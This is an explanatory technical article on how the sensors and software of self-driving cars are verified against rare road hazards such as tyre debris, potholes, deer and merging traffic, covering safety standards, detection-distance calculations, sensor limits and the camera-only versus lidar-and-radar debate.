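# Verifying the software and sensors of self-driving cars: merging, potholes, debris and animals on the road

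## How a self-driving car works and why rare hazards are hard to verify

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can drive itself, for part or all of a trip, with nobody supervising. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system (ADS) and grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives alone, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system drives only within stated limits, where it must handle problems without human help. A Level 5 system has no such limits. Robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel are Level 4.

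The stated limits are called the operational design domain (ODD). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses the term for the specific conditions in which a driving system should function, including place, time, weather and the state of the car, such as its speed or computing capacity. A developer can exclude snow from the domain, or roads above a certain speed limit. It is much harder to exclude a mattress that falls off a truck, a hole that opened overnight, a deer, or a driver who will not let anyone merge from a slip road. Hazards like these can appear on almost any road worth serving, so the developer has to show in advance that the car will respond acceptably.

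### From a tyre tread to the brakes

A strip of tread from a truck tyre, lying in a motorway lane at night, is a fairly ordinary piece of debris. Detached vehicle parts account for about 29% of debris crashes in the Michigan police reports used in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), and the great majority of those parts were tyres.

The car first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record light, lidar times the reflections of laser pulses, and radar does something similar with radio waves. The tread is black, lies on dark asphalt and is a few centimetres high, so a camera may record almost no contrast and a lidar only a handful of reflections. Rubber also reflects radar weakly, and software often discards weak echoes from stationary things at road level because drain covers would otherwise trigger the brakes. All of this can happen when every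 part is working. ISO's examples of sensor trouble include the optical properties of the windscreen, vibration at the mounting point and a layer of ice.

Perception, the software that turns sensor signals into objects, free space and road surface, then has to interpret the few signals it gets. It can recognise the tread as belonging to a class it was trained on, or it can register an unidentified object in the lane. Tread rarely has its own class. Perception may miss it, mistake it for a tar patch, or report it in one frame and lose it in the next, so that the tracking software drops it as noise. Engineers can lower the threshold for reporting an object, but this causes more false positives, or reports of hazards that are not there. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

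Prediction estimates where everything around the car will be over the next few seconds. This is easy for a tire tread lying still on the road, but harder for one that a truck has just thrown into the air. The tread may also make the car ahead brake or the car alongside swerve, so predicting that both will keep their speed and direction can be worse than making no prediction.

The planner chooses a path and a speed. When there is debris such as tire tread on the road, it can drive over it, brake, or change lanes. The right choice depends on the object's height and stiffness, which the perception system may not have supplied. Crash figures suggest that human drivers often choose badly. The AAA Foundation estimates that from 2018 to 2023, about 6 people died per 1,000 crashes in which a driver had first tried to avoid debris, compared with 0.8 per 1,000 crashes in which a vehicle struck debris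 or was struck by it. A planner that always swerved hard to avoid debris would therefore be a poor one, but the figures don't prove that hitting the object is safer, because they leave out drivers who swerved and avoided a crash.

The brakes and steering act last, and their effect depends on the tyres and how wet the road is. Each earlier stage also takes time, during which the car keeps moving.

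An error in one component can affect later steps in this chain, but it does not always change how the car drives. If the camera misses the tread, this does no harm as long as the lidar detects it. ISO calls a component's inadequate result an "output insufficiency", which may cause hazardous behaviour alone or only together with others. A list of component errors is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will do something dangerous.

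### Separate modules or one network

The chain above is modular software, in which separate programs pass defined data to each other. The alternative is an end-to-end network, a single neural network that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. Engineers train all its steps together on recorded driving instead of specifying what each step passes to the next.

Dividing the software into modules lets engineers check each stage separately. They can check whether perception reported the tire tread, compare the reported distance and height with measured values, and, after a crash, find the stage at which the tread was lost. ISO's standard for this kind of problem follows the same division, with separate clauses on verifying the sensing, the planning algorithm, the actuation and then the integrated system. But information is also lost between modules. Once perception has rejected a faint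 detection, the planner cannot take it into account. A module may also contain a neural network whose inner workings nobody can read.

Engineers can inspect an end-to-end network's inputs and outputs, including any extra outputs the developer trains it to produce, such as a picture of the objects around the car. The picture helps, but it may show a tire tread that had no effect on the driving command. Supporters accept this limitation for the sake of flexibility. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew in February 2026 that end-to-end models give a vehicle more ability to reason about scenes it has never encountered.

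Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes a possible drawback of end-to-end networks in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He suspects that once such a network has learned a bad habit, engineers may struggle to find the training data that will remove it. He points to a school district's failed attempt to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, but he labels the link to end-to-end training as speculation. Neither he nor Carlson offers a measured comparison of the two designs on the same hazards, so it remains unclear which handles rare events better. It is much clearer that the designs differ in what an inspector can examine.

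### Verification, validation and the case nobody wrote down

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that a system which meets them is safe enough in real use. Suppose a car is required to detect every object taller than 20 centimetres at 150 metres. A test team can verify this quickly by setting out boxes on a track, but the car can pass and still hit a piece of tyre tread 10 centimetres high.

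Validation needs its own standard, which ISO calls an acceptance criterion, such as a limit of one accident per a given number of kilometres. ISO pairs this with a validation target, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. Rare hazards make both verification and validation difficult. Someone must think of a hazard before anyone can write a requirement for it, and a road test provides no information about a hazard until it has run long enough to encounter it.

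Koopman argues that, for safety purposes, an edge case is anything missing or under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. He rejects the common usage among engineers and journalists, who usually use the term to mean a rare or odd situation.

- A situation can fall in a gap between clusters of training data. A system trained on dry roads and on rainy ones may treat a damp road after rain as either, arbitrarily.
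- It can be an outlier, far from everything in the data, as a frozen or flooded road would be for that same system.
- It can be a legitimate but rare event of the very world that the data sample, and be absent only because the sample was too small. Koopman's example is dry pavement made slippery by spilled oil or sand.
- It can be a new combination of familiar things. A pedestrian with one hand on a fixed stop sign means: stop, then go. A road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole means: stay until the sign turns. Every element is in the data in both scenes.

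Koopman compares rare events that are missing from the data to lottery jackpots. A Powerball ticket has a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the grand prize, so someone who studies a million tickets will probably find no winner and may conclude that grand prizes do not exist. Severe crashes are also rare enough to be missing from a large sample, which may lead to the same mistake.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case more formally, as a sensor reading x and correct label y whose joint probability under the training data is close to zero (P(x, y) ≈ 0). A corner case is semantic if a new object appears in an otherwise familiar image, and co-variate if the objects are familiar but the whole image has changed, as in fog. The definition depends on the data set, so a tread can be a corner case for one company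 and not for another, and it stops being one when engineers add enough treads to the training data. Schmidt and colleagues note that an earlier, example-based scheme listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Their own definition applies to single sensor samples, so it does not capture dangers that depend on time or on what the car cannot see, such as a child who may step out from between parked cars.

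Koopman's definition of an edge case is somewhat circular, because it includes any mistake the car makes that isn't caused by an equipment defect. Under this definition, calling a mistake an edge case no longer excuses it, but the definition also hides the difference between data that engineers never collected and data that they had but could not get the network to learn from. The school buses may belong to the second group. Tech Brew uses the everyday meaning and does not count them as edge cases, because they are common.

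The long tail is the large set of rare kinds of event that are each unlikely but together frequent. In an invented example with 10,000 kinds of hazard, each of which a car meets on average once in 100 million miles, the car meets some hazard about every 10,000 miles. A data set of 10 million miles will on average lack about 90% of the kinds, and the car will meet an unseen kind about every 11,000 miles. A data set ten times as large will still lack about 37% of them, and the car will meet an unseen kind about every 27,000 miles, so the interval grows only about two and a half times. Real tails are harder to cover because many events are far rarer than the ones in this example.

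### Two standards for two kinds of danger

Carmakers already had a mature method for dealing with broken parts and software bugs. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety, and applies only to hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent the injury. They use the three ratings to assign an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and checking. A brake controller needs level D if a memory fault could disable the brakes at speed. The rating for driver control loses most of its meaning in a car without a driver.

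This method does not catch the tread on the motorway, because the car can hit it even when the camera and computer work and the program runs exactly as written. ISO acknowledged this gap in 2011, when it excluded the nominal performance of such systems from the standard's scope.

ISO 21448 fills the gap by covering the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but is not good enough. The standard distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency. In an insufficiency of specification, the design documents never covered the case, such as what to do at an uncommon road sign. In a performance insufficiency, a technical ability falls short, such as the range of a sensor. Either can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. For the tread, the triggering condition might be black rubber on wet asphalt at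 night, and the insufficiency might be the short distance at which perception can detect it. The hazardous behaviour is that the car holds its speed. The standard also covers the shortcomings of machine-learning algorithms.

SOTIF sorts scenarios, meaning described traffic situations, into a grid of four areas. The examples in the cells are invented.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a large box in daylight, and tests confirm it. | Engineers know that the car detects tread too late on wet nights. |
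| Unknown | The car would stop for a kayak, but nobody has tried. | The car would take a coiled hose for a road marking, and nobody has thought of it. |

Engineers try to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown. When they know a scenario is unsafe, they can improve the sensors or software, or restrict the function, for example by keeping the car off fast roads on wet nights, and then test again. They first have to find the unknown ones through analysis, simulation, long road trials or reports from cars in service. Nobody can count the unsafe scenarios that are still unknown, so a developer can only argue that the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all known hazards have been treated, is low enough.

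The 2022 edition extended the standard to all levels of automation and added a clause on the period after release. It also covers remote staff whose advice can affect the car's decisions. Koopman thinks robotaxis will depend on such staff for a long time. ISO lists *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) as "to be revised". Approval rules determine whether a company must follow either standard.

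### How often these hazards cause crashes

National crash databases in the United States have no reliable code for debris, so AAA Foundation researchers read 901 Michigan police reports of crashes that might have involved debris, worked out what share actually did, and applied those shares to national totals. They estimated an average of 53,287 police-reported debris crashes a year for 2018 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 47,314 to 59,260. The method assumes that Michigan resembles the rest of the country, but it corrects for suspected crashes that did not involve debris, a serious source of error. Debris was a factor in 74% of the suspected crashes without injury but only 28% of those with a death or serious injury. Earlier data from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, had suggested about 440 debris deaths in 2010, six times the Foundation's new yearly estimate of deaths.

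The foundation's study of crashes with animals, published in October 2026, covers 2020 to 2024. La Opinión's *EE.UU. registra más de 350,000 choques con animales al año* (2026) reports the study's yearly averages. The last row of the table gives NHTSA totals for scale.

| United States, per year | Crashes reported to police | People injured | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, 2018–2023 | 53,287 | 5,467 | 72 | AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety |
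| Animals, 2020–2024 | 353,800 | 49,725 | 277 | La Opinión |
| All crashes, 2023 | 6,138,359 | 2,442,581 | 40,901 | NHTSA |

Other counts of animal crashes differ because they measure different things. *Fatality Facts 2024 Collisions with fixed objects and animals* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists 210 deaths in 2024, but it includes only crashes that began with an impact on an animal. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) was also planned to include drivers who crashed while trying to avoid one. Police reports miss many minor crashes. According to Boston 25 News' *November is peak deer-collision season*, the insurer State Farm estimates more than 1.6 million US claims for animal collisions between July 2025 and June 2026.

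The animal crashes are concentrated in certain conditions, so a self-driving car's exposure to them depends on its operational design domain. About 70% happen in darkness or at dawn or dusk, 62% in rural areas, and 32% in October and November. CoastTV's *AAA research finds drivers account for half of all animal-related crash deaths* adds that most occur on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or more. An urban robotaxi service that stays off fast roads avoids much of this exposure, so its record will provide little evidence of how well its cars handle deer.

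Neither study covers merging or potholes, since a pothole is not an object in the road. The lack of numbers for either does not mean the numbers are small.

Even the hazards for which figures exist are rare per mile driven. NHTSA's 2023 rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles implies about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that mileage, police record an animal crash roughly every 9 million miles and a debris crash every 60 million. A death from debris occurs about once every 45 billion miles. These are averages over all roads and mostly human drivers, and the years don't match exactly, but they show the order of magnitude a developer faces.

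### Why the four hazards need different evidence

Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving technology company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that odd sights, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, are easier edge cases than those involving human behaviour and reasoning. His company has an interest in selling reasoning, but the distinction is useful, and the four hazards include both kinds.

Developers cannot know in advance what kinds of debris a car will encounter. Officers in the Michigan sample recorded sofas, ladders, kayaks and barbecue grills, and in about a fifth of the debris crashes they could not name the object. No list of object classes will cover every case, so the perception system has to detect objects it cannot identify, and testers have to choose a sample of objects to represent the rest.

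Because a pothole is part of the road, the car's perception system must detect it within a surface it otherwise marks as drivable. The system must also judge the pothole's depth, which a film of water can hide. But a pothole does not move and engineers can measure its size, so it is the easiest of the four to turn into a written requirement.

With animals, the harder problem is prediction. Deer made up 77% of the animals in a review of 147 fatal US crashes that IIHS cites, so developers can train perception systems on the most important species. But a deer may stand still, cross, or turn back halfway, and it doesn't follow lanes or signals.

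A merge can be hard to verify even when nothing about it is unfamiliar, because its outcome depends on how other drivers react to the car. When the car signals, the driver behind may open a gap or close it. Testers cannot tell from a recording of an earlier merge how that driver would have reacted if the car had moved differently, so they have to simulate the driver. If the simulated driver yields too readily, an unsafe merge will look safe.

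## What the sensors must detect, and from how far away

A car that detects an obstacle too late will hit it, however good its planner is. The car's speed, brakes and reaction time determine how far away it must detect the obstacle, and that distance determines how fine a detail the sensors must resolve.

### From speed to distance

The car covers some ground before the brakes act and more while it slows down. If v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the required detection distance is

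d = v t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the car travels at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance, s. The brakes must remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv², by applying a force ma over that distance, so ½mv² = mas. The mass cancels, which gives s = v²/(2a).

At 65 mph (29.1 m/s) with a delay of half a second, the car travels 14.5 m before it begins to slow. Firm braking on a dry road, at 6 m/s², takes another 70 m, for a total of 85 m. On a wet road, a more cautious assumption of 4 m/s² raises the total to 120 m.

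| Speed | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) | Angle that an object 15 cm high spans at the wet-road distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 16 m | 21 m | 0.41° |
| 45 mph | 44 m | 61 m | 0.14° |
| 65 mph | 85 m | 120 m | 0.07° |
| 75 mph | 110 m | 157 m | 0.05° |

The half second is also an assumption, and it leaves little time to spare. A lidar that scans ten times a second needs about 0.3 seconds to record an object three times, and the planner and the brakes still have to act after that. At 65 mph, the car travels another 2.9 m for every extra tenth of a second. This distance grows with speed. *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022) puts the effect of a 0.2-second processing time at about 17 m for racing cars at 300 km/h.

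Steering around an obstacle can take less room than stopping. In the racing team's experiments, the detection distance needed for a reliable evasive manoeuvre levelled off at about 100 m once speed exceeded 200 km/h, while braking distance keeps growing with the square of speed. But a racing car has a wide track and very good tyres, while a car on a public road cannot count on an empty lane beside it. The AAA Foundation's debris figures also give little reason to rely on swerving, so stopping distance is the safer basis for a detection requirement.

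Some researchers call for much longer detection distances. *AevaScenes* (2026), a data set for long-range lidar, calls for detection at 400 m at 60 mph, which gives the car about 15 seconds before it reaches the object. The formula gives only 103 m for that speed on a wet road. Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *Telescope*, call for more than 500 m for heavy trucks at high speed, citing braking distance. Yet a truck at 65 mph that detected an obstacle 500 m away could stop by slowing at only 0.9 m/s². The longer distances leave room for gentle braking, an early lane change or a very slippery road. They are sensible design goals, but a car that doesn't meet them won't necessarily crash.

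### How small an object looks at 120 metres

An object 15 cm high at 120 m spans about 0.07 degrees, roughly a seventh of the width of the full moon. Whether a lidar hits the object depends on the gap between the lidar's scan lines. If neighbouring lines are α radians apart, the gap between them at distance r is rα, so a line is certain to hit an upright object of height h only out to r = h/α.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) describes an example lidar that sits 2.18 m above the road, covers 20 degrees from top to bottom and has a range of 75 m. If it had 64 evenly spaced scan lines, they would be 0.32 degrees apart. At that spacing, at least one line is certain to hit a 15 cm object only within 27 m. Even if the lidar's pulses reached 120 m, the lines there would be 66 cm apart and would hit fewer than one in four such objects. To guarantee that one line hits the object at 120 m,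 the lines must be no more than 0.07 degrees apart. To guarantee three, they must be no more than 0.024 degrees apart.

A small experiment in an orchard supports this kind of geometric calculation. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) used the width of the reflective strips on safety vests and the angle between the sensor's beams to calculate that a robot was guaranteed to detect the strips from up to 3.6 m away. In tests with pedestrians, the detection rate fell beyond roughly that distance. The robot could stop within 1.4 m, which left a safety margin that a car on a motorway often lacks.

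A lidar must return enough laser points from an object for software to distinguish it from noise and from the road. According to *AevaScenes*, objects beyond about 150 m have fewer than ten points each, which makes them hard even for people to label. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared four lidar configurations at the roadside and found that sparse points harmed the detection of small and slender objects most. With a 32-beam lidar, the overlap between the software's box around a car and the car's true outline had already fallen to about 69% at 20 to 40 m.

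Cameras divide the view more finely. An 8-megapixel camera typically produces an image 3,840 pixels wide. With a telephoto lens that covers 30 degrees, it has 128 pixels per degree, and the 15 cm object is about nine pixels high. With a wide lens that covers 120 degrees, the object is just over two pixels high. Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel imager for its sixth-generation system. With the same wide lens, the object would be about three pixels high, because doubling the number of pixels improves the resolution in each direction by only about 40%.

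Ewen and colleagues argue that cameras are the most practical choice for very long distances because lidar resolution falls with the square of distance. The number of camera pixels on an object falls in the same way, but there are far more of them to begin with. Detection at long range is still poor. Beyond 250 m, Ewen and colleagues raised mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false reports, from 0.185 to 0.326. This is a large improvement on earlier methods, but still too low to base emergency braking on.

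*TruckDrive* (2026), a data set of motorway driving recorded with 8-megapixel cameras, shows objects at distances where they would be smaller than a pixel in older city data sets. But only 9.6% of it was recorded at night, according to *AevaScenes*, and most animal crashes happen in poor light.

### What each sensor measures and misses

A camera measures the brightness and colour of light. It is the only one of these sensors that can read a sign or a brake light, and it can detect a soft object such as a mattress as easily as a hard one. But it needs contrast, and black rubber on wet asphalt has almost none. At night, dipped headlights may leave the rubber nearly unlit at 120 m. A single camera also doesn't measure distance directly. Software has to infer it from the object's size, its position on the road or its movement between images, which is harder when the object's shape matches nothing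 in the training data.

A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. The amount of light that returns is roughly proportional to the object's reflectivity and falls with the square of distance, as long as the object fills the beam. A lidar can therefore detect an object that reflects 5% of the light at only about a quarter of the distance of one that reflects 80%. If it can detect a white car up to 400 m away, it may detect dark rubber only up to 100 m away, which is short of the 120 m that the formula requires.

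The lidar in *AevaScenes* sends out a continuous beam of changing frequency instead of pulses, a method called FMCW. It measures how fast each point is moving towards or away from the sensor, and it stayed accurate in a scene where sun glare badly affected the camera. Speed readings are valuable for distant vehicles but do little to distinguish a tyre tread from the road under it, because both are stationary.

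A radar measures relative speed as well as distance. Its waves pass through fog and darkness, but the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object whose echo is 10,000 times weaker than a car's at the same range disappears at a tenth of the distance. Rubber, foam and cardboard all reflect weakly. A radar with an angular resolution of one degree cannot resolve details smaller than about 2 m at 120 m, so it may not distinguish a low box from a sign above the road. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) warns that radar may overlook rocks, baskets, jerrycans and even children. Railway engineers add lidar to detect these smaller obstacles and compare each scan with a stored model of the empty crossing. A moving car has no such fixed background because the scene around it keeps changing.

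A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it is good at finding people and large animals at night. But debris that has lain on the road for an hour may be almost the same temperature as the asphalt, which makes it hard to see in the image. Thermal cameras also have low resolution. In a typical image, which spreads 640 pixels across 30 degrees, the 15 cm object at 120 m is only about 1.5 pixels high.

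| Sensor | Rain and fog | Glare | Darkness | Dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Drops blur the image and fog removes contrast | Bright light can saturate part of the image | Shows only what lamps illuminate | Hides part of the view |
| Lidar | Droplets scatter the light | Sunlight can add noise | Almost no effect | Weakens or blocks the beam |
| Radar | Little effect, except in very heavy rain | No effect | No effect | Thin dirt matters little, but wet snow can block it |
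| Thermal camera | Thick fog absorbs the radiation and rain evens out temperatures | Headlights have little effect | Almost no effect | Weakens or blocks the radiation |

Lidar works well at night but less well in bad weather. Rain, fog and snow shorten its range, weaken the returning light and create false points, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026). The false points can make software brake for a cloud of spray, and a filter that removes them may also remove the few real points on a small object. Dirt is easier to deal with. Waymo's sixth-generation cars clean raindrops, road grime and ice off their cameras, and rely on lidar and radar when a camera's view is still poor.

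### A requirement that a car can fail

A tester can check a claim such as "the car detects debris at 120 m" only if it specifies the type of debris, the weather and how often the car detects it. Waymo (2024) says that its sixth-generation sensors provide overlapping views up to 500 m away, day and night and in a range of weather. Without an object size, a reflectivity and a success rate, that range could apply to a truck or to a tyre.

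For collision avoidance, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* requires a detection to provide only the distance to the obstacle, within a known error, and the line on the road that the car must not cross. The car doesn't need to know what the object is, although the later decision about whether it may drive over the object requires more information.

A requirement could then read as follows, with invented numbers. On wet asphalt at night, the car must report at least 99% of objects that are 15 cm high, 30 cm wide and reflect 5% of laser light, before it comes within 120 m of them. It must keep reporting them until it has passed them or stopped. With the same software and settings, it must brake hard for nothing at most once in 10,000 miles. Engineers would write similar requirements for other sizes, surfaces and weather.

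The 99% must refer to objects, not images. A car at 65 mph takes 2.75 seconds to go from 200 m to 120 m from an object, so a camera taking ten images a second has about 27 chances to detect it. Suppose a test contains 100 objects and the software finds them in 90% of the images. It may have missed each object in two or three images and reported all 100 in time. Or it may have found 90 objects in all of their images and the other ten in none. Both cases score 90%, but in the second the car would have hit ten objects.

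Research benchmarks are getting closer to this point but haven't reached it. *CLOCs-R* (2026), which adds radar to a camera and lidar, reports results separately for four distance bands, the farthest from 100 to 200 m. The stopping distance on a wet road is near the start of that band at 65 mph and near its middle at 75 mph, so a single figure for the band can't confirm detection at either distance. Its experiments also begin with cars, which are much easier to detect than a piece of tire tread.

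The limit on false positives prevents a developer from passing the test with a system that reports everything. It has to be set per mile or per hour, because nobody can count the objects that aren't there. At ten images a second, a false report in one image out of a million means one every 28 hours, or about every 830 miles at 30 mph. If the car meets a real hazard every 10,000 miles, it will make about 12 false reports for each real one. The software can suppress most of these by checking that a hazard appears in several images, but each extra image lengthens the delay t.

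Regulators have started to ask for such figures. In July 2026 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) as part of an investigation into the company's driver-assistance system. The agency asked for the maximum distance at which the system detects an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and separately the maximum distance at which it classifies one. It also asked for counts of correct and false reports from the software that recognises poor visibility, the thresholds Tesla used, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced needless braking. The letter sets no minimum for any of these, but it shows that a regulator can request the numbers without prescribing a sensor.

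Detection distance can also set the maximum speed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a lidar algorithm that groups neighbouring points by geometry and uses no neural network. In the simplest form of the result, the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar. For a required minimum height, such as 10 cm, this gives the greatest distance at which detection is guaranteed, and that distance limits the speed. For the lidar described earlier, one line is certain to hit a 15 cm object at 27 m, which would permit about 29 mph on a wet road. The real algorithm needs more than one line, so its limit would be lower. The paper's example also assumes that a road rule keeps every obstacle above the minimum height, but debris can be shorter.

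### How to measure detection on a track

A test team first measures each object's size and its reflectivity at the lidar's wavelength. It surveys the object's position and drives the car towards it from well beyond the expected detection range. For each approach, the team records the distance at which the car first detects the object and whether the car later loses track of it. The team repeats the approach with the object further left or right. It also varies the load in the car, because load affects pitch, and a small change in pitch can move a scan line onto or off a low object. It then repeats all these runs in rain, at night, with a low sun and with dirt on the sensor covers. The team also drives past an empty spot repeatedly to measure how often the car reports an object that isn't there.

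The share of objects a car reports falls with distance, often along an S-shaped curve such as P = 1/(1 + e^((d − 160)/8)), where d is the distance in metres. A car with this curve reports half the objects at 160 m and 99.3% at 120 m. If rain shifts the curve 20 m closer, the car reports only 92.4% at 120 m. The distance at which it reports half the objects has fallen by an eighth, but it misses about eleven times as many objects at 120 m. An average range is therefore a poor guide to safety. The team needs actual counts at the required distance, because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends.

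A team needs many test approaches to show that a car detects an object reliably. If the car reports the object in time in all of 299 independent approaches, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 99%. To claim 99.9%, it needs 2,995 approaches without a miss. Five sizes, three surfaces and four kinds of weather make 60 combinations, which require almost 18,000 approaches at the 99% level. Teams that know which combinations are hardest can reduce the number by testing those first.

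Testers may guess wrong about which objects the sensors will miss. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) tested a shunting locomotive's obstacle detection in simulation, using plain cubes as obstacles. Their edges ranged from 0.5 m, the size of the smallest object the locomotive had to recognise, to 3 m. The software generally detected cubes below 2 m but missed the largest ones, because the default settings of its clustering program did not group their lidar points into an object. A team that had tested only the smallest cube would have approved the software. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track, because its digital map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points and placed the rails slightly wrong. Schäfer and Cichon judged each run by whether the locomotive crashed or stopped safely, so errors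 outside the sensors also counted.

With plain shapes, a team can vary one dimension at a time, which is harder with a collection of sofas and ladders. But tests with plain shapes can't show that the software will recognise a type of road hazard that is new to it.

### Why two sensors can miss the same object

If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of objects, and their misses are independent, both miss the same object in 0.01% of cases (1% × 1%). The claim that using several sensors makes misses negligible is based on this calculation.

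Now suppose that a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both sensors. These shared misses alone account for 0.1% of objects. The remaining 0.9% of misses in each sensor coincide by chance in another 0.008%, so the total is about 0.11%, eleven times the first result. In general, with p as the miss rate of each sensor and β as the share of misses with a common cause, the joint miss rate is

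βp + ((1 − β)p)²

A third sensor with the same weakness barely helps, because the rate cannot fall below βp, which is 0.1% here. Finding and removing the shared cause would help much more.

Weather can produce the same effect even when the sensors have nothing in common. In another invented example, each sensor misses 0.1% of objects in clear air and 9.1% in fog, and a tenth of all encounters happen in fog. Each sensor then misses 1% of objects on average, and both miss the same object in 0.083% of cases, even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather. Multiplying the two averages would give only 0.01%, because that calculation ignores the fact that fog affects both sensors at once.

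Some shared causes of failure are physical. An object 15 cm high is small for every sensor, a truck ahead blocks all of them at once, and fog scatters both visible light and laser light. Others are in the car, such as a common power supply, clock or mounting. The least visible are in the software. If one network combines all the signals and its training data contain no ladders, it may discard a ladder that three working sensors have detected. As Bansal and colleagues point out, copies of a system don't protect it from faults that all the copies share. Engineers instead use different inputs or algorithms for the same task. Bansal and colleagues do this in their own safety layer, which has a geometric check alongside the neural network.

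The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as their number. If a report from either sensor is enough to make the car respond, the joint miss rate is low, but the car responds to false positives from both. If both sensors must report an object, false positives become rare, but the miss rate rises to almost 2%, worse than with one sensor. Real systems combine the signals in more complicated ways, but a developer who claims redundancy still has to show which reports from a single sensor can make the car brake.

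A track test can measure what share of the misses have causes common to both sensors. If each sensor misses 1% of objects, 10,000 approaches should produce about 100 misses per sensor. Both sensors would miss the same object about once if their misses were independent, but about 11 times if a tenth of each sensor's misses had shared causes. The team must record each sensor's output separately, before the software combines them, and report the results for each kind of weather, since an average over mostly clear days would hide the effect of fog.

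### Cameras alone or with lidar and radar

Tesla uses only cameras for its driving software, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. Waymo's sixth-generation car has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

Supporters of using only cameras point out that humans drive with two eyes and no laser. Roads, signs and brake lights are made for vision, and a camera records far more detail than any other sensor at the same price. If a radar picks up a weak echo where the camera shows an empty lane, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice means a missed obstacle or needless braking. Carmakers can also put cheap sensors in millions of cars, which then record more rare events. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, says that experts had always insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps, and that Tesla is showing safe,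 comfortable and affordable autonomy with cameras alone. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in a post cited by NHTSA that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". FSD (Full Self-Driving) is a Level 2 system, which a human driver must supervise.

Waymo argues that cameras have physical limits, so self-driving cars also need radar and lidar. When low sun saturates a camera's pixels, they record no information about the car ahead, and no amount of training can recover it. Radar and lidar fail for different reasons, so at least one of them may still detect the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists as its first lesson that "multimodal sensors are indispensable". In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice-president for onboard software, calls cameras remarkable but says they are not enough on their own. A TechRadar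 headline attributes a similar view to Waymo's chief executive: *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*.

The fact that people drive using their eyes is limited evidence that cameras are enough for a self-driving car. Human drivers have tens of thousands of fatal crashes a year in the United States, and developers usually promise to do better. People can also slow down, lower a visor or decide not to drive. But adding other kinds of sensors has limits too. On a foggy night, lidar loses range along with the camera, and radar may not detect a piece of rubber. Using all three therefore protects a car much better against a truck hidden by the fog than against debris.

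The most detailed public evidence concerns Tesla. In March 2026 the US agency NHTSA published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, which covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian. Tesla had begun to replace a combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, and had added software to recognise when glare, fog or dust degraded the view. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to recognise the condition or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might well have helped in these further crashes, because a vehicle is large and has a strong radar echo.

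Tesla's approach is to make better use of the camera, and it told investors in April 2025 that a method it calls direct photon-counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Software that works on the raw output of the image sensor can keep contrast that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't restore light that fog has scattered or dirt has blocked. According to Tesla's analysis, a separate update to the software that recognises poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know then when Tesla had deployed the glare update or in which cars.

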